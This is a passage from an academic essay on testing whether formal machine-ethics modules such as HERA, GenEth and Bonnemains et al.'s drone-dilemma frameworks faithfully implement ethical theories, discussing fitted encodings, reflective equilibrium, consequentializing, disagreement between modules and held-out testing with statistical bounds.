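Evidence can still support a hypothesis built to fit it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating the average test score of a class. The average is bound to fit the scores, but they support it extremely well because a false average would not have fitted them. Mayo contrasts this with a study of infant training that looked for correlations between many childhood experiences, such as weaning, and many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs to check, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. For Mayo, a test is severe only if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. An encoder who tries ten encodings and publishes the one that matches is more like the infant-training researchers.

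Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, go further and defend using the same data to adjust a model and to support it. They object to the common view among climate scientists that these tasks require separate data. Their simplest example compares a straight line, y = at + b, with a curve, y = at² + b, each with some random error. The numbers a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each model has 16 versions. The probability that the straight-line model L gives to the data E is a weighted average over its versions:

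> P(E | L) = P(E | L₁,₁) × P(L₁,₁ | L) + … + P(E | L₄,₄) × P(L₄,₄ | L)

Each version's weight is its plausibility before the data arrive, assuming that the straight-line model is true. The same data show which version fits best and support whichever model has the higher average. Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who used past temperatures to estimate how much aerosols affect the climate. They compared models with natural and human influences to models with human influences alone. The versions that performed best on their statistical test all included both kinds of influence. The temperature record therefore supported those models and also narrowed the estimate for aerosols.

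The same reasoning applies to modules, with encodings in place of parameter settings. Suppose that either HERA's means condition or Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test is the faithful rendering of double effect, and that Encodings A and B of the transplant are equally plausible. HERA's condition forbids the operation only under Encoding B, so it gives the textbook verdict a probability of 1/2, while the deletion test forbids the operation under both encodings and gives the verdict a probability of 1. The textbook answer therefore favours the deletion test by a ratio of 2, even though an encoder could get a match from either formula. If Encoding A is the more accurate description and deserves a weight of 3/4, the ratio is 4.

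Steele and Werndl are right that fitted data can be evidence. But on their account, how strongly the data support a theory depends on how many of the plausible encodings give the textbook answer and how plausible those encodings are. A paper that prints one successful encoding shows only that there is at least one. A builder who uses this defence has to list the reasonable alternatives, including the ones that gave the wrong verdict.

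The encoder also has to assign the weights without relying on the textbook answer. Steele and Werndl illustrate the mistake of counting evidence twice with a detective who decides, from an earring and some hair at the scene, that a rich guest is the most likely murderer. The detective can't then cite the same earring and hair to become even more confident. Similarly, an encoder who finds Encoding B more plausible because the transplant ought to come out as forbidden counts the textbook answer twice if she also treats the match as support for her formula.

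Comparing two formulas is also easier than establishing that one of them is faithful. Establishing faithfulness requires the probability of a match under every alternative, including formulas that nobody has written yet. Steele and Werndl call the unspecified alternatives a "catch-all" and consider their probabilities very difficult to estimate. The 50% in the four-case illustration is such a guess, so a comparison between named rivals is more trustworthy.

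### The case for adjusting the module

A builder might object that some textbook answers partly define the theory, so they shouldn't be treated as independent measurements of it. An act-utilitarian module that forbids the transplant on the bare facts of the story implements some other theory. The builder has to keep changing the module until it permits the operation, and it would be absurd to leave the mistake in place just to keep the test independent. Kant's own verdict on the false promise is nearly as central to defining his theory.

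This is correct, and it explains why failing such a case is disqualifying. If a faithful module cannot fail, one failure shows that the module is not faithful, provided the encoding is accurate. But this doesn't make passing strong evidence. Someone who makes a thermometer by marking zero where the mercury stands in melting ice can't cite that reading as proof that the thermometer is accurate at 40 degrees. If its reading in melting ice keeps changing, though, the thermometer is faulty.

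Reflective equilibrium, a method many moral philosophers accept, can further support the objection. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it to justify rules of inference. In his account, we amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls named the method and used it to justify his theory of justice. Norman Daniels later argued that the equilibrium should be wide, and also include background theories such as accounts of what a person is. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe the process as going back and forth between commitments and theory, adjusting each to the other until they agree.

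On this view, the researcher who changed her footbridge encoding was doing ordinary philosophy. She had a firm judgement about the case and only a tentative formal account, so she changed the account. She also did not have to treat judgements about cases as a fixed foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a passage in which Rawls says that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular situations to abstract conditions on a moral theory.

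A formal model helps to show why this need not be viciously circular. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun model an agent who alternately revises her commitments and her theory. Each revision balances how well the theory accounts for her current commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how close the commitments remain to her initial ones. According to a summary from DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy group, the process in this model always reaches a fixed point, where neither the commitments nor the theory changes any further. Beisbart and colleagues also argue that the adjustments can improve the agent's commitments. She can revise either a judgement or a principle, so she is not simply using each to prove the other. An adjustment that improves agreement between them can still make the position worse if it makes the theory less systematic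 or takes the agent too far from her initial commitments.

### What equilibrium can justify

A builder who appeals to this method has to let the textbook answers change too, as Thomson's answer about the bystander did, rather than adjust only the encodings. Making a special exception for each case also makes the account less systematic, which counts against it in the formal model. Baumberger and Brun likewise argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

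Reflective equilibrium, even when properly applied, justifies a moral view; it doesn't show that a formalization is faithful to a theory someone has already stated. Suppose a builder starts with act utilitarianism, finds its verdict on the transplant unacceptable, and revises the formula until it forbids the operation. The result may be a better theory of ethics, but it is no longer a faithful formalization of act utilitarianism.

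A defender could answer that Kant's theory is not settled in the way a utility calculation is. Scholars interpret Kant by comparing his general statements with his verdicts on examples and revising their reading of each in light of the other. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the scholars are working out what Kant's theory implies and need not accept it. The process could justify choosing one formula over another as a reading of Kant. But the commitments that matter would then be Kant's own, including his verdicts on suicide and the false promise, and popular opinion about a trolley would have little authority. The builder would also have used Kant's verdicts to choose the formula, so she could not count the formula's agreement with them as a separate test.

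Different builders might also arrive at different formulas. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but they found it surprisingly difficult to get a community of them to converge on a small number of equilibria. Two teams could therefore each bring a formula into agreement with Kant's texts and still disagree about the next case. That agreement with the texts would not show which formula was more faithful.

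The defence also does not remove the difference between failures and successes. Suppose a faithful module gives the textbook answer on 90% of fixed encodings and an unfaithful one on 50%. A single failure is then five times as likely to come from an unfaithful module as from a faithful one, and it lowers a prior of 30% to about 8%. By contrast, suppose the encoder can repair 80% of wrong verdicts from either kind of module. A faithful module now matches 98% of the time and an unfaithful one 90%, so a single success raises 30% to only about 32%. One failed match under a constrained encoding is much more informative than one success under a free encoding. (A failure that remains after the encoder has tried to repair it is just as damaging, but she will seldom have one to report.)

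### Different theories with the same verdicts

A module that gave the right verdict on every case anyone could describe, with all the encodings fixed in advance, could still implement the wrong theory. Philosophers who practise "consequentializing" take a theory that does not judge acts by their outcomes and construct a consequentialist counterpart, ranking outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the original theory's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the aim as producing the same verdicts, or nearly the same, in every possible world. Most who have attempted this hoped to keep consequentialism while avoiding the implications of utilitarianism that people find hardest to accept.

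Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of an absolute ban on lying. In a consequentialist version, each agent must treat her own lies as infinitely bad. She then avoids lying whatever the benefits, as the ban requires, but does so to bring about the outcome that ranks highest for her. James Dreier maintains that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdict on every act, and Douglas Portmore has defended a similar claim.

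The technique is easy to reproduce in HERA. Add a consequence called `person_used`, worth −100, which occurs when the agent uses someone's body to save others. Operating in the transplant case now scores −1 + 5 − 100 = −96, while refraining scores −4, so the utilitarian formula forbids the operation. The same addition makes it forbid pushing the man off the footbridge. Throwing the switch still scores 4 against −4 and remains permissible. A formula that only adds up values has now reproduced the textbook column for Kant. (It also makes throwing the switch a duty, so an encoder who wanted it to be merely permissible would have to give both options the same total.)

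A builder can imitate an ethical theory without intending to. The penalties in the Asimov robot from Nallur's review, for example, turn a set of rules into a ranking of outcomes. If a builder keeps increasing a penalty until a supposedly Kantian module gives the expected answer, she may be building a consequentialist imitation of Kant. Matching verdicts can't distinguish a theory from a perfect imitation, however many there are, because each verdict is equally likely under both, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

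Some philosophers doubt that consequentializing works so generally. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Hurley (2022) argues that it fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. He thinks a successful counterpart must reproduce the verdicts and also be a substantive version of consequentialism. If Hurley is right, the HERA example is not a genuine consequentialist version of Kant's theory. But this doesn't help someone checking a module, because a program can return the right verdicts without a substantive theory behind it.

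Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, identifies a limit that is more useful for testing. Starting from the idea of maximizing the good, he defines consequentialism precisely and shows that several sorts of moral theory do not fit the definition. One sort allows strict moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A maximizing theory with a finite list of options always permits at least one, because at least one has the highest total. HERA's utilitarian formula also does this, whatever values the encoder chooses. If a theory forbids every option in some case, an imitation that works by maximizing will therefore get that case wrong. This test won't help with a Kant module, because Kant denied that duties can genuinely conflict.

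## How fitted encodings misreport disagreement between theories

Many systems run modules for several ethical theories on the same case, and their builders report whether the theories agree. These reports depend on the encodings as much as any single verdict does. If a builder fits each module to the textbook answers for its theory, the modules' verdicts will differ wherever the textbook answers do, and we learn nothing new about the theories from the disagreement. A new case has no textbook answers to fit, so the builder's free choices can create a disagreement or hide one.

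### What builders use disagreement for

Lindner and colleagues want a robot to hesitate or consult people when HERA's principles conflict. They also value agreement among the principles, since a plan that is permissible under several of them may be acceptable to more people.

In the planner by Kolker and colleagues, the people who must approve the system rank the theories in advance, and theories can share a rank. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) objects that some systems with several theories apply only one to each decision, because a ranking or a higher-level rule selects it. If such a system falsely reports a conflict, it could apply only one theory to a decision on which all of them agree. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single verdict with a distribution over consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, learned from 450 cases,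 and suggests that it can help people analyse ethical disagreement.

### HERA's three principles on three dilemmas

Lindner and colleagues report the following verdicts.

| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
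| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |

They state that they chose these principles because the principles lead to different evaluations of the three dilemmas. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the table can't show how often the theories disagree in general.

The lie is the only action that double effect forbids and utilitarianism permits. A care robot tells Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. Lindner and colleagues assign −1 to his false belief and +5 to his health. The belief is a but-for cause of his health, so the lie violates the means condition. They also consider attaching the −1 to the lie itself, which violates the act condition instead, so double effect forbids the lie under both encodings.

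A third encoding changes the verdict. Suppose the false belief is worth 0, but Mr. Smith later discovers the lie and loses trust in the robot:

```
trust_lost := false_belief     value −1
```

His loss of trust does not cause his health, and the direct consequences add up to 4, so lying meets all five conditions. Double effect and utilitarianism now both permit it. Someone who thinks that deceiving people wrongs them even if they never find out will reject this encoding, but the five conditions do not include that view about deception.

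How much the theories disagree also depends on how one counts "not applicable" entries. If those entries are left out, utilitarianism and double effect disagree on one of three options. If refraining counts as permissible, as Lindner and colleagues describe it for the trolley and the lie, the two theories disagree on four of six. If the aim condition is applied literally, double effect forbids refraining, and the theories disagree on one of six.

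Disagreement between principles may also predict how hard people find a dilemma. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, predicted that people would find a dilemma harder if the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict on it. The principles conflict on the trolley switch, where each option kills someone whom the other spares, but agree on the boat, where the biggest man dies either way. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision*, asked 60 participants which of two dilemmas was harder. Participants chose the boat as harder less often than either the trolley switch or a case in which doctors can save a pregnant woman or her triplets. There was no significant difference between the latter two.

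The researchers point out that their findings do not depend on whether avoided deaths earn points. That is true for these two principles, though the same choice decides the double-effect verdict on the switch. It would matter more if the encoder added a consequence worth −1 for the crew having killed someone, because throwing the man overboard would then be worse than refraining in one respect. The Pareto principle would permit both options, while utilitarianism would still require throwing him, and the boat would count as a hard dilemma too. The participants' answers give some reason to leave that consequence out of a model of how people see the case, but few encodings have any such outside support.

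### Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's modules

The effect of free choices is easiest to see in a system whose authors print their assumptions. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, formalize three theories and apply them to a dilemma of their own about a military drone. Their modules call each decision "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined", and work as follows:

- The utilitarian module accepts a decision, and rejects the alternative, if both its good results and its bad results are preferable to those of the alternative. If neither decision wins both comparisons, both are undetermined.
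- The deontological module checks a label that the encoder gives the decision. It accepts "good" and "neutral" decisions and rejects "bad" ones.
- The double-effect module requires the same label to be good or neutral. It also requires that no bad result be a way of bringing about a good one, and that the bad results be proportional to the good ones.

The authors say they "designed and refined" these frameworks using published dilemmas and the drone dilemma itself, so the drone dilemma was not a held-out case, even though it was new to the literature.

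The footbridge encoding labels pushing the man "bad" and doing nothing "neutral" by assumption. The deontological verdict against pushing him follows directly from the first label, and relabelling the push as neutral would reverse it. Double effect would still reject the push, because the man's death is the means of saving the five. It also rejects doing nothing, on the ground that five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved, so it leaves the agent with no acceptable decision.

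Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016), shows how much such labels can affect a comparison of theories. It measures the similarity of two theories by how often their modules return the same verdict. Across the switch, the footbridge and a drone case, the authors found consequentialism and deontology quite different, with double effect close to both.

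Four of those verdicts per module come from the switch and the footbridge. The consequentialist and deontological modules agree on one of the four, and the deontological and double-effect modules agree on two. If the push is labelled neutral instead, these counts swap, and deontology looks closer to consequentialism than to double effect. If the push stays bad but doing nothing is also labelled bad, because the agent stands by while five people die, the deontological and double-effect modules agree on all four. The agreement shown in the chart therefore depends at least as much on the labels as on the theories.

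### The drone dilemma

An allied drone has orders to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it can do so, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue its mission and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians. The modules return these verdicts:

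| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the aggregation rule |

Bonnemains and colleagues present the case as a way to show discrepancies between the theories' judgements. But each discrepancy depends on at least one choice that the theories do not settle.

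The utilitarian verdicts come from a ranking of people above goods. Without it, the module cannot compare the civilians with the factory, and both decisions are undetermined. The ranking makes even the smallest harm to people worse than any loss of goods. A utilitarian would want to know how many civilians are in danger, how badly they might be hurt, and how many lives might depend on the factory, but the story doesn't include any of this.

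The deontological module accepts both decisions because the authors assume both are "good". Someone who thinks the drone has a duty to protect civilians could label continuing the mission "bad", and both the deontological and the double-effect modules would then reject it.

If both labels stay "good", the double-effect verdict on continuing the mission depends on how the module compares a set of bad results with a set of good ones. The authors offer two aggregation rules:

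- EachForOne requires every bad result to be proportional to at least one good result. The authors assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to the factory's safety, so the mission passes.
- OneForEach requires every good result to have at least one bad result proportional to it. The drone's survival is one of the good results, and harming civilians is not proportional to that, so the mission fails.

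OneForEach is hard to defend as an account of proportionality, which favors EachForOne. If the factory's safety were the only benefit, the mission would pass OneForEach, but adding the drone's survival as a further benefit makes it fail. Adding harms, by contrast, can make a decision pass but never make it fail. In an example from the 2016 paper, Sam steals a sweet, feels guilty and is punished. The theft satisfies OneForEach because his guilt is proportional to the sweet, even though his punishment is not. EachForOne responds to added harms and benefits in the right direction, but it cannot add harms together, so any number of them can pass if each is proportional to the same benefit.

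With EachForOne, double effect accepts the mission and utilitarianism rejects it. The verdicts differ because the two modules value the same facts differently, not because the theories themselves disagree. The utilitarian module ranks people above goods without exception, while the double-effect module treats harm to people as about as important as the factory's safety, or less important. If it also treated harm to people as outweighing any benefit to goods, it would reject the mission too.

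Blocking the missile raises the problem of closeness again. The authors treat the drone's destruction as the means of saving the civilians, and conclude that double effect "forbids the sacrifice of oneself". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a standard illustration of the doctrine is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, intending to shield others and merely foreseeing his own death. An encoder who follows that account would make both the civilians' safety and the drone's destruction depend on the drone stopping the missile:

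```
missile_stopped := block
people_safe     := missile_stopped
drone_destroyed := missile_stopped
```

If the drone survived the impact, the civilians would still be safe, so its destruction is not a means of saving them and double effect permits the decision. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disputes the usual description of the soldier. If someone else shoved him onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him as a means, and Kagan thinks we should say the same when the soldier jumps. The authors' encoding is therefore defensible, but it reflects one position in a philosophical dispute.

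Two changes remove every disagreement in the table. If the drone's destruction is a side effect of stopping the missile, and continuing the mission is "bad", all three modules accept blocking the missile and reject continuing the mission.

### What the authors say about subjectivity

Bonnemains and colleagues are unusually open about these choices. They describe the models as their own interpretations and acknowledge that somebody has to select which facts matter and decide which are positive. They warn that ranking people above goods regardless of magnitude could lead to questionable conclusions. They also find it hard to label a decision without its context, since people are likely to judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. They write that proportionality depends on common sense and personal convictions, and that different aggregation rules can produce different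 results.

They argue that a formal approach lets us locate such subjectivity more precisely. Their paper supports this, because a reader can trace each verdict to a printed assumption. But they vary only the aggregation rules and the ranking of people above goods, so they do not test whether changing the other assumptions would change the verdicts in the drone case. They conclude that an agent needs several theories to get the widest possible view of a situation. That may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it, since much of the variety comes from the inputs.

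### False disagreement and false agreement

A false disagreement occurs when modules return different verdicts because of how someone encoded the case, although the theories would agree on an accurate description. The drone table may contain several. A robot that consults its users whenever its modules conflict would then ask them about cases on which the theories agree, and they might learn to ignore it.

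False agreement occurs when modules return the same verdict because they rely on the same mistaken description. For example, all three of HERA's principles permit throwing the switch when the encoder writes that five people will die unless someone does. Suppose the encoder has missed that the trolley's brakes work and it would stop before reaching them. On the correct description, throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 + 5 = 6, so utilitarianism forbids throwing it. The Pareto principle also forbids it, because refraining saves one more person and harms nobody. Double effect forbids it because the only direct consequence is a death. One wrong line therefore produces three mistaken permissions, and because the principles agree, nothing prompts the robot to ask anyone.

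This is probably the more dangerous error, because unanimous verdicts look like confirmation. If three teams built separate causal models, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the brakes, all three would miss them only 0.1% of the time. With one shared model, the chance of missing them is 10%, no matter how many principles the builder applies to it.

Giving each theory its own representation solves only part of the problem. In Kolker and colleagues' planner, each theory has its own way of judging outcomes, but all use the same states and probabilities. In their insulin example, a diabetic who waits has a 60% chance of dying in the first hour. If that figure is wrong, it can distort the judgements of both a theory that counts deaths and one that compares the risks of violating a duty.

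### Comparing disagreement within and between theories

A builder can estimate how much disagreement comes from the theories by running every module over all the defensible encodings of a new case. She should fix the principle formulas first, then list the encodings and the reason for each before seeing any verdicts. The list has to vary the causal links as well as the values and labels, because comparing encodings can't reveal a mistake they all share.

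Suppose there are four equally plausible encodings. The utilitarian module permits the action in all four, while the double-effect and Kantian modules each permit it in two. Now imagine that two people each pick an encoding at random, independently of each other. If one module permits the action in a share *p* of the encodings and another in a share *q*, the chances of getting different verdicts are:

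> within one theory: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
>
> between two theories: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

| | Utilitarian | Double effect | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Double effect** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Kantian** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The double-effect and Kantian modules disagree with each other half the time, but two people's encodings of either theory disagree just as often, so this comparison gives no sign that the two theories differ. Without the same-theory figures, all three theories would seem equally far apart, because each pair disagrees half the time.

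The utilitarian module's verdict never varies with the encoding. Its disagreement with double effect is 1/2, while the average disagreement within the two theories is 1/4. The difference between these two figures always equals (*p* − *q*)², which here is (1 − 1/2)² = 1/4. The conflict therefore comes partly from the theories' formulas and not only from the choice of encoding.

Independent draws can also hide a real difference. Suppose the double-effect and Kantian modules each permit the action in two encodings. If these are the same two, the modules never disagree about the same description. If each module permits the action in exactly the two encodings where the other forbids it, they always disagree, but the table is the same. When modules share encodings, the builder should therefore also compare their verdicts on each encoding. If only one theory uses a particular input, such as a deontological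 label, she can hold the shared facts fixed and vary that input separately.

HERA's paper contains a published example of this. Lindner and colleagues consider a robot that does not know whether deaths and cakes are good or bad, and has to choose between killing three people and baking a cake. They run each principle on four versions of the values:

| Deaths | Cake | Utilitarian: kill | Double effect: kill | Utilitarian: bake | Double effect: bake |
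|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Bad | Good | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Good | Bad | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Good | Good | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |

Nobody would defend all four versions as descriptions of real values. Each principle permits each action in two of them. The two principles never disagree about killing, but they disagree about baking in half the versions. This difference comes from the theories. Utilitarianism permits only the better of two results, even when both are bad, while double effect permits both if both are good and neither if both are bad.

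The robot's overall confidence hides this difference. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its belief that baking is permissible is 0.80 under both principles, and Lindner and colleagues write that the principles now agree. But the two versions in which the principles give opposite verdicts on baking still have a combined probability of 0.32.

A paired comparison can also show what a disagreement depends on. In the drone dilemma, with people ranked above goods and both decisions labelled "good", blocking the missile is acceptable under utilitarianism whether the drone's destruction is a means or a side effect. Under double effect, it is acceptable only if the destruction is a side effect. The theories therefore disagree only when the destruction is described as a means.

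*Formal Raising* (2026) argues that a formal system should report when it cannot decide, so that a higher layer can request human input. The paper considers the case where two actions violate the same principles to the same degree, but its advice also applies to a module whose verdict changes between defensible encodings. If a drone reported only that two theories conflict, its operator would have to choose between utilitarianism and double effect. It could instead ask the operator whether destroying the drone counts as a means of saving the civilians.

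## Testing on cases the encoders have not seen

A builder who has already adjusted her module on the trolley and transplant cases can still test its fidelity on held-out cases, which she does not see until she has fixed the principle formula and the rules for writing encodings. Other people then encode each story without seeing the expected verdict. If the module gives the same verdicts as specialists in the theory, nobody can have produced the match by adjusting the encodings to fit.

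### The procedure

1. The builder fixes the principle formula, the software version and a written set of encoding rules.
2. Specialists in the theory write new cases and give a verdict on each, with reasons.
3. Other people encode the cases without seeing the verdicts.
4. Someone compares the encodings and measures how often the encoders agree.
5. The builder runs the module once on every encoding.
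6. The builder reports every failure and every change she makes afterwards.

The encoding rules should settle choices like those HERA leaves to the encoder, so that an encoder cannot attach the harm to the act in one case and to a later result in the next. But any fixed rule will suit some cases badly, and the builder has to accept the resulting failures.

The specialists should not have helped to write the formula, because builders who choose their own cases tend to choose ones that their module can represent. Nallur found no generally accepted test cases in 2020, so the specialists will probably have to write new ones, and they need instructions about what mix of cases to include. If the right verdict is "forbidden" in 24 of 30 cases, a module that forbids everything scores 80%. A set for Kant's formula of humanity also needs cases on which the formula and double effect give different verdicts,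 because they give the same verdicts on the three canonical cases. Each case should specify whether a person or a machine acts, since Dennis and colleagues point out that the right action for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. This is the most demanding step. If three specialists each judge 30 cases, they have to write 90 verdicts with reasons, and few people are qualified to do it.

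Blind encoding stops encoders from working backwards from the verdict, as the researcher did with the footbridge. Their own moral views may still affect how they describe a harm. Loaded wording makes this more likely, so they should write "the man dies" rather than "she sacrifices the man". If several modules share an encoding, as in HERA, the encoders do not need to know which theory is being tested. They will need training, and they can practise on the canonical cases because those results will not be counted.

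Running the module only once stops the builder from trying variants until one works, but it also means a typing error can waste a case. She can reduce this risk by first checking that every file loads and contains no circular equations, as long as the check does not display any verdicts.

Once the builder has seen the results, the cases are no longer held out. She can use the failures to repair the formula, but she then needs new cases to test the repair. If she reports only the score after the repair, readers will mistake a fitted result for a prediction.

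### Agreement between encoders

At least two people should encode each case independently, because they may read the same story differently. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, separate the facts of a situation from the moral objectives that apply to it, and note that subjective interpretation often shapes the facts as well. In one of their examples, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians if it stays on Route A and two if it turns onto Route B. The next scenario adds the pedestrians' ages, but puts two children on Route A and three adults on Route B. An encoder who takes this as a new case will record that staying on Route A kills fewer people, while one who thinks the routes were swapped by mistake will record that it kills more.

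The percentage of choices on which two encoders agree can be misleading, since they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two encoders decide in 20 cases whether the victim's death is a means to the rescue, and they agree in 16 (80%). If each calls the death a means in 10 cases, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.6. If each calls it a means in 16, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and κ falls to about 0.38.

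Low agreement usually means the encoding rules or the stories are too vague. The encoders can clarify the rules without spoiling the test, because they have not seen any verdicts yet. They should report both the original and the improved level of agreement. The builder should stay out of this discussion, since she knows her module well enough to predict how each clarification would affect its verdicts.

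Measuring how often differences between encodings change the verdict is also useful, because some differences are harmless. If two encodings of a case produce opposite verdicts, at most one can match the specialists. If this happens in 20% of cases, the module's average accuracy over the two sets of encodings cannot exceed 90%, however good the formula is. A builder who reports accuracy only for the better set hides this limit.

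### What a small sample can show

A module that makes no errors on a few held-out cases may still be wrong often. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

> highest compatible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four cases, this is 53%. A module that is wrong 53% of the time would still pass all four about one time in twenty.

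| Held-out cases | Highest compatible error rate with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |

If a system answers ten or more cases without a mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. A builder who wants to claim an error rate below 5% therefore needs about 60 cases without a mistake.

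These limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test. Specialists do not draw their cases at random from all possible situations, so a perfect score on 30 medical cases is little evidence of how the module would handle cases about self-driving cars. The cases also have to be independent. If the 30 cases are really ten stories with three variations each, the module may succeed or fail on all three variations together. In the worst case, the 30 successes count as only ten, and the limit is 26%.

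Four held-out cases are still useful. If the specialists agree on the verdict in a case and the encoders agree on its description, even one failure probably means the formula has a fault.

### GenEth and its ethical Turing test

Anderson and Anderson (2014) made an early attempt to include unseen cases with their ethical Turing test. They used it on GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts. To enter a case, an ethicist compares two actions and rates how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, on a small scale of whole numbers. GenEth subtracts one action's ratings from the other's, then searches for a rule that accepts the preferred action in every case and never accepts the rejected one.

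One set of cases concerns whether a car should take control from its driver. In one case, the driver sees an object ahead and moves into a clear lane. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so the ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control. From six cases like this, GenEth produced a rule with five alternative clauses. One clause favours an action that keeps better to the speed limit, unless it scores at least two points worse on preventing harm.

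GenEth is bound to match the cases it learned from. If two cases have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add another duty or widen a scale until the ratings differ. Adjusting the encodings to fit the verdicts is a sensible way to discover what ethicists consider relevant, but it means that only new cases can test the rule. Also, a rule that needs five clauses to cover six cases may not capture much of a general pattern.

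The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, responding to patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of these, 17 repeated the training cases and 11 were new. Five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project, answered them. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. The project's ethicist agreed with GenEth every time, and the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%).

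Anderson and Anderson do not give a separate score for the 11 new questions, although a chart shades each disagreement. Judging from the totals alone, the four outside ethicists' agreement with GenEth on those questions could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. But Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions, including the 11 new ones. Measured against the majority, GenEth made no errors on the new questions, but a sample of 11 is small enough that this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 24%.

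GenEth gave the most popular answer to every question, so 88% was the highest score that any program giving one answer per question could have achieved with these five ethicists. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the score by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more clearly. They may well be right, but the score would rise because the ethicists agreed more with each other, without any improvement in GenEth's rule.

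The paper doesn't specify who rated the new cases or whether that person knew the expected answers, which could affect the results. In one new case, a driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. Suppose that, for the speed limit, the encoder enters −1 for leaving the driver in control and +1 for taking control. The published rule then favours taking control. If she considers the speeding too slight to count and enters 0 for both options, the rule favours leaving the driver in control. An encoder who knew the ethicists' answer could therefore produce a match whichever option they favoured.

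GenEth's rules summarize the verdicts of the ethicists who trained it. Unlike a module for Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, they have no earlier theory to represent faithfully, so this test would not measure that kind of fidelity even with blind encoding. The new questions test whether ethicists accept the results of applying the rules to other cases.

### Guarini's networks

The philosopher Marcello Guarini separated training cases from test cases more thoroughly. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights) to classify moral cases, without giving it any moral principles. He was exploring a suggestion by the particularist Jonathan Dancy, who thinks people can tell right from wrong without such principles. Guarini concluded that a network might be able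 to classify cases in a nontrivial way but would have more trouble reclassifying them.

In a later article (2013), Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Each case describes Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, with phrases for motives and consequences such as self-defence, revenge or saving many innocent people. The network reads a case one phrase at a time and classifies the action as permissible or impermissible.

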